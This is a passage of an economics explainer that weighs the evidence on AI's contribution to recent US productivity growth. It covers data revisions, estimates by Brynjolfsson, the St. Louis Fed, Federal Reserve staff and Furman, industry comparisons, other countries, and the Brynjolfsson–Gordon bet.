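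The next revision could be larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish revised productivity figures for the third quarter on 8 December 2026. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government has already raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the whole increase belongs to nonfarm business, which makes up about 76% of GDP, and hours stay the same, productivity growth would rise by:

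0.9 ÷ 0.76 = 1.2 percentage points

The annualised rate would then be 4.8% instead of 3.6%, and growth over the year would be about 2.4%.

IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) explains that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had new data on software prices. They changed the deflator, so the same spending counted as more software. This weakens the case for crediting AI with the growth figure.

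### Brynjolfsson's 2.7%

Erik Brynjolfsson's claim that productivity had taken off relied on early data of this kind. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarises his February article in the *Financial Times*. Brynjolfsson noted that the official count of new jobs for 2025 had been cut sharply, while forecasters' running estimate put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. In his view, the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve.

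Three weeks later, the official figure for 2025 came out at 2.2%. One reason for the difference may be that GDP growth in the fourth quarter was much weaker than expected. The first official estimate was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* reprinted in The Nightly. The estimate has since fallen to 0.2%.

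One weak quarter has little effect on an annual average, so it can't explain the whole difference. But Brynjolfsson may have measured growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, which was 2.8% in the official March release. In that case, replacing 3.7% with 0.2% would lower his estimate by about 0.9 percentage points, to 1.8%, before any revisions to the other quarters.

The gap between output growth and employment growth in 2025 was also not unusual. GDP grew by 2.2% and employment by 0.1%. According to The Economist, output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950. Almost all of those years came before generative AI.

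Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics. Brown noted that output in the information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution to productivity. However, some of these firms make AI or the software around it. As with computer makers in the 1990s, their gains are weak evidence that their customers have benefited.

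Executives mostly told investors that AI's productivity gains were still to come. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 transcripts of American companies' earnings calls from 2000 to 2025. About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of other sentences about productivity.

Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained productivity growth to confirm a lasting change. Growth averaged 2.0% in the first three quarters of 2026, or about 2.4% if the December revision is as large as the GDP figures suggest. Neither rate would be a clear acceleration from 2025.

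### How the St. Louis Fed found 1.9%

The "excess cumulative" growth of 1.9% that Rogelberg cited in *Fortune* comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They compared two growth rates. Productivity grew by 1.43% a year in 2015–19 and by 2.16% a year from the last quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. Over those two and a half years, the difference adds up to:

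1.0216²·⁵ − 1.0143²·⁵ = 1.055 − 1.036 = 0.019

By the end of the period, output per hour was therefore higher than it would have been at the old growth rate by about 1.9% of its starting level, or about 0.7 percentage points a year.

The calculation can't show what caused the extra growth, because AI is not one of its inputs. One could use the same subtraction to attribute the 1.9% to any other event of late 2022. The result also depends on the comparison period. There was no excess growth relative to the average since 1947, which is 2.2%.

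Bick and colleagues separately estimated AI's contribution, as described in SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. They asked a national sample of workers how much time generative AI saved them, and the reported savings came to 1.6% of all US working hours. Using a standard model of the economy, they estimated that this time saved had raised productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release.

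AI could therefore explain about two-thirds of the excess growth if workers judged their time savings correctly and used the time to produce more. Both conditions are doubtful, because the programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged their own savings and employees may keep the time they save for themselves.

### The case that AI's part is small

In their Federal Reserve Board staff paper, however, Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the rise in growth mostly predates the current AI technology. They still think large and persistent effects are likely in the future.

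The timing of US productivity growth gives some reason to doubt that AI was its main cause. Productivity grew fastest in 2024, but only 5% of businesses used AI in February of that year, according to the Census Bureau. By December 2025 the share had risen to 18%, while productivity growth had slowed. AI may still have helped in 2025 as another source of growth faded.

Productivity growth had also picked up before ChatGPT's release. The St. Louis estimate and the official figures for the whole period since late 2019 together imply growth of roughly 1.9% a year from late 2019 to late 2022, compared with 1.5% in 2007–19. The 1.9% is approximate because it combines figures from different releases, but it suggests that much of the rise came before generative AI. Economists have proposed other causes, such as the wave of new businesses founded since 2020 and the tight labour market of 2021–22,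 when many workers moved to better jobs.

Total factor productivity looks weaker than labour productivity. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that allows for how hard firms use their workers and machines. In a boom, a factory may run an extra shift on the same equipment, which raises ordinary TFP without any improvement in technology. The bank therefore subtracts an estimate of this effect:

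adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in the use of labour and capital

Adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) grew by just 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, the St. Louis Fed reported in a June update. The adjustment removes the growth that comes from firms using their workers and machines more intensively. If TFP grows by 1.2% in a year when firms use them 1% more intensively, adjusted TFP grows by only 0.2%.

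If Triplett was right that Solow meant TFP, this is the closest current parallel to Solow's remark. But it covers only one year, which ended with an unusually weak quarter. The adjustment for how hard firms use their staff and equipment is an estimate, because nobody observes this directly. The series also leaves out any growth that came from buying more capital, including AI servers, and Sytsma finds that capital deepening has driven much of the recent growth in labour productivity.

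Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, made a similar calculation. He told Yicai in July 2026 that TFP had not driven the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and that TFP had fallen in 2026. He spoke before the stronger figures for the second and third quarters were published.

### Furman's estimate

In the same Yicai article, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, took a position between Brynjolfsson's and Mihov's. He thought AI had certainly helped productivity but was not necessarily the main reason for its growth, and that it might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. The article gives no calculation for this number, so it is best treated as an informed judgement.

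Furman calculated that productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, 0.6 percentage points a year faster than in 2007–19. The difference adds up to about four points over six and a half years, and AI would account for about an eighth of it.

Furman divided firms into three groups. Some have lost productivity because they hired people to explore AI and have not yet learned to use it well. Most have hardly used it. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and have gained a great deal. That share is close to the 11% of firms in the executive survey that reported any effect on productivity. Furman expects growth to settle at around 2.5% a year as more firms learn to use AI.

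The estimates of what AI has already added to US productivity can be compared directly, although they cover slightly different periods.

| Estimate | Period | Total gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, in *Firm Data on AI* | Three years to November 2025 | 0.24% |
| Employees, in *Firm Data on AI* | Three years to December 2025 | 0.49% |
| Furman | End of 2019 to mid-2026 | About 0.5 percentage points |
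| Bick and colleagues | Since ChatGPT's release, as of 2025 | Up to 1.3% |

A gain of 0.5% over three years is less than 0.2% a year. Official productivity growth changed by almost a full percentage point between 2024 and 2025, so the national figures would look much the same whether AI had added 0.5% or nothing. Slok's claim that AI is absent from those figures is true only in the sense that its effect can't be detected.

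### Comparing industries

Economists can learn more by comparing industries that use AI heavily with industries that don't. They also need to know how fast productivity was growing in each group before ChatGPT.

| Productivity growth, % a year | 2015–19 | 2023–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that use AI heavily | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Industries that use AI lightly | 1.0 | 1.8 | +0.8 |

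In 2023–25 the heavy users grew 2.7 points faster, but they had already been growing 2 points faster before generative AI existed. AI could have caused only the remaining 0.7 points, and only if nothing else affected the two groups differently. If the heavy users produced a fifth of national output, those 0.7 points would add 0.14 points to national growth.

In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) compared each industry's productivity with the share of its firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity typically grew about two percentage points a year faster in an industry where that share was ten percentage points higher.

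This result compares growth rates in a single period, so it doesn't account for any earlier lead. There probably was one, because the four industries that contributed most to growth after 2022 (retail, information, professional services, and property and rental) also contributed most in the 2010s.

Çakır Melek and Miller then checked whether AI use could explain which industries had increased their contribution to national growth since the 2010s. The relationship almost disappeared, and AI use explained less than 3% of the differences. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, although fewer manufacturers use AI. This comparison also has a weakness, because a large industry can add a lot to national growth with only a small improvement.

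They also found that a few industries accounted for the faster growth. National productivity growth in their data rose from 1.2% to 2.5% a year, but the industries that contributed least, which make up 64% of the economy, had together added nothing since 2022. This pattern is consistent with the early effects of a new technology, but also with a recovery in mining or a few good years for retailers.

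Bick and colleagues ran a similar test using workers' reports of time saved. For each additional percentage point of hours saved, an industry's productivity growth was about 2.7 percentage points higher relative to its earlier trend. Time savings alone can't explain a difference that large, since workers who save 1% of their hours can normally produce only about 1% more. Bick and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be causal.

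The industry study by Highfill and Samuels at the Bureau of Economic Analysis also linked AI to faster productivity growth, but the result depended on which year's AI use they chose. All three studies find some connection between AI and productivity but cannot show that the connection is causal.

The evidence would be stronger if a gap widened as more firms adopted AI, especially if the same industries also sped up abroad. Even then, researchers would miss any gain that reached every industry equally.

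### Britain, Germany and Australia

In the other countries in the executive survey, Britain, Germany and Australia, output per hour was little higher in 2024 than in 2019, while in the United States it grew by about 11% from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024. British figures are less reliable than usual because too few households have been answering the official labour force survey, but the American lead is too large for this to explain.

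Firms in all four countries can buy the same AI models. American firms use AI more than the others, but the executives' answers don't suggest that this explains the difference in growth. American and German executives reported the same average gain from AI, and Australian executives reported twice that. Other differences, such as the jump in European energy prices in 2022, probably matter more.

### The bet on the 2020s

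Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a public $400 bet on how fast US productivity will grow this decade. They registered it on Long Bets, a website for long-term wagers. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace it was "more of a reputational bet". He wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Ten years of growth at 1.8% would raise output per hour by 19.5%, and growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019 has already raised it by about 15.8%. The increase still needed is:

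1.195 ÷ 1.158 = 1.032, or 3.2%

Brynjolfsson needs productivity growth of about 1% a year over the remaining three and a quarter years to win the bet. He would still win if growth fell back to its 2007–19 rate of 1.5%. The bet counts growth from every cause and includes years before ChatGPT, so he could win even if AI added almost nothing.
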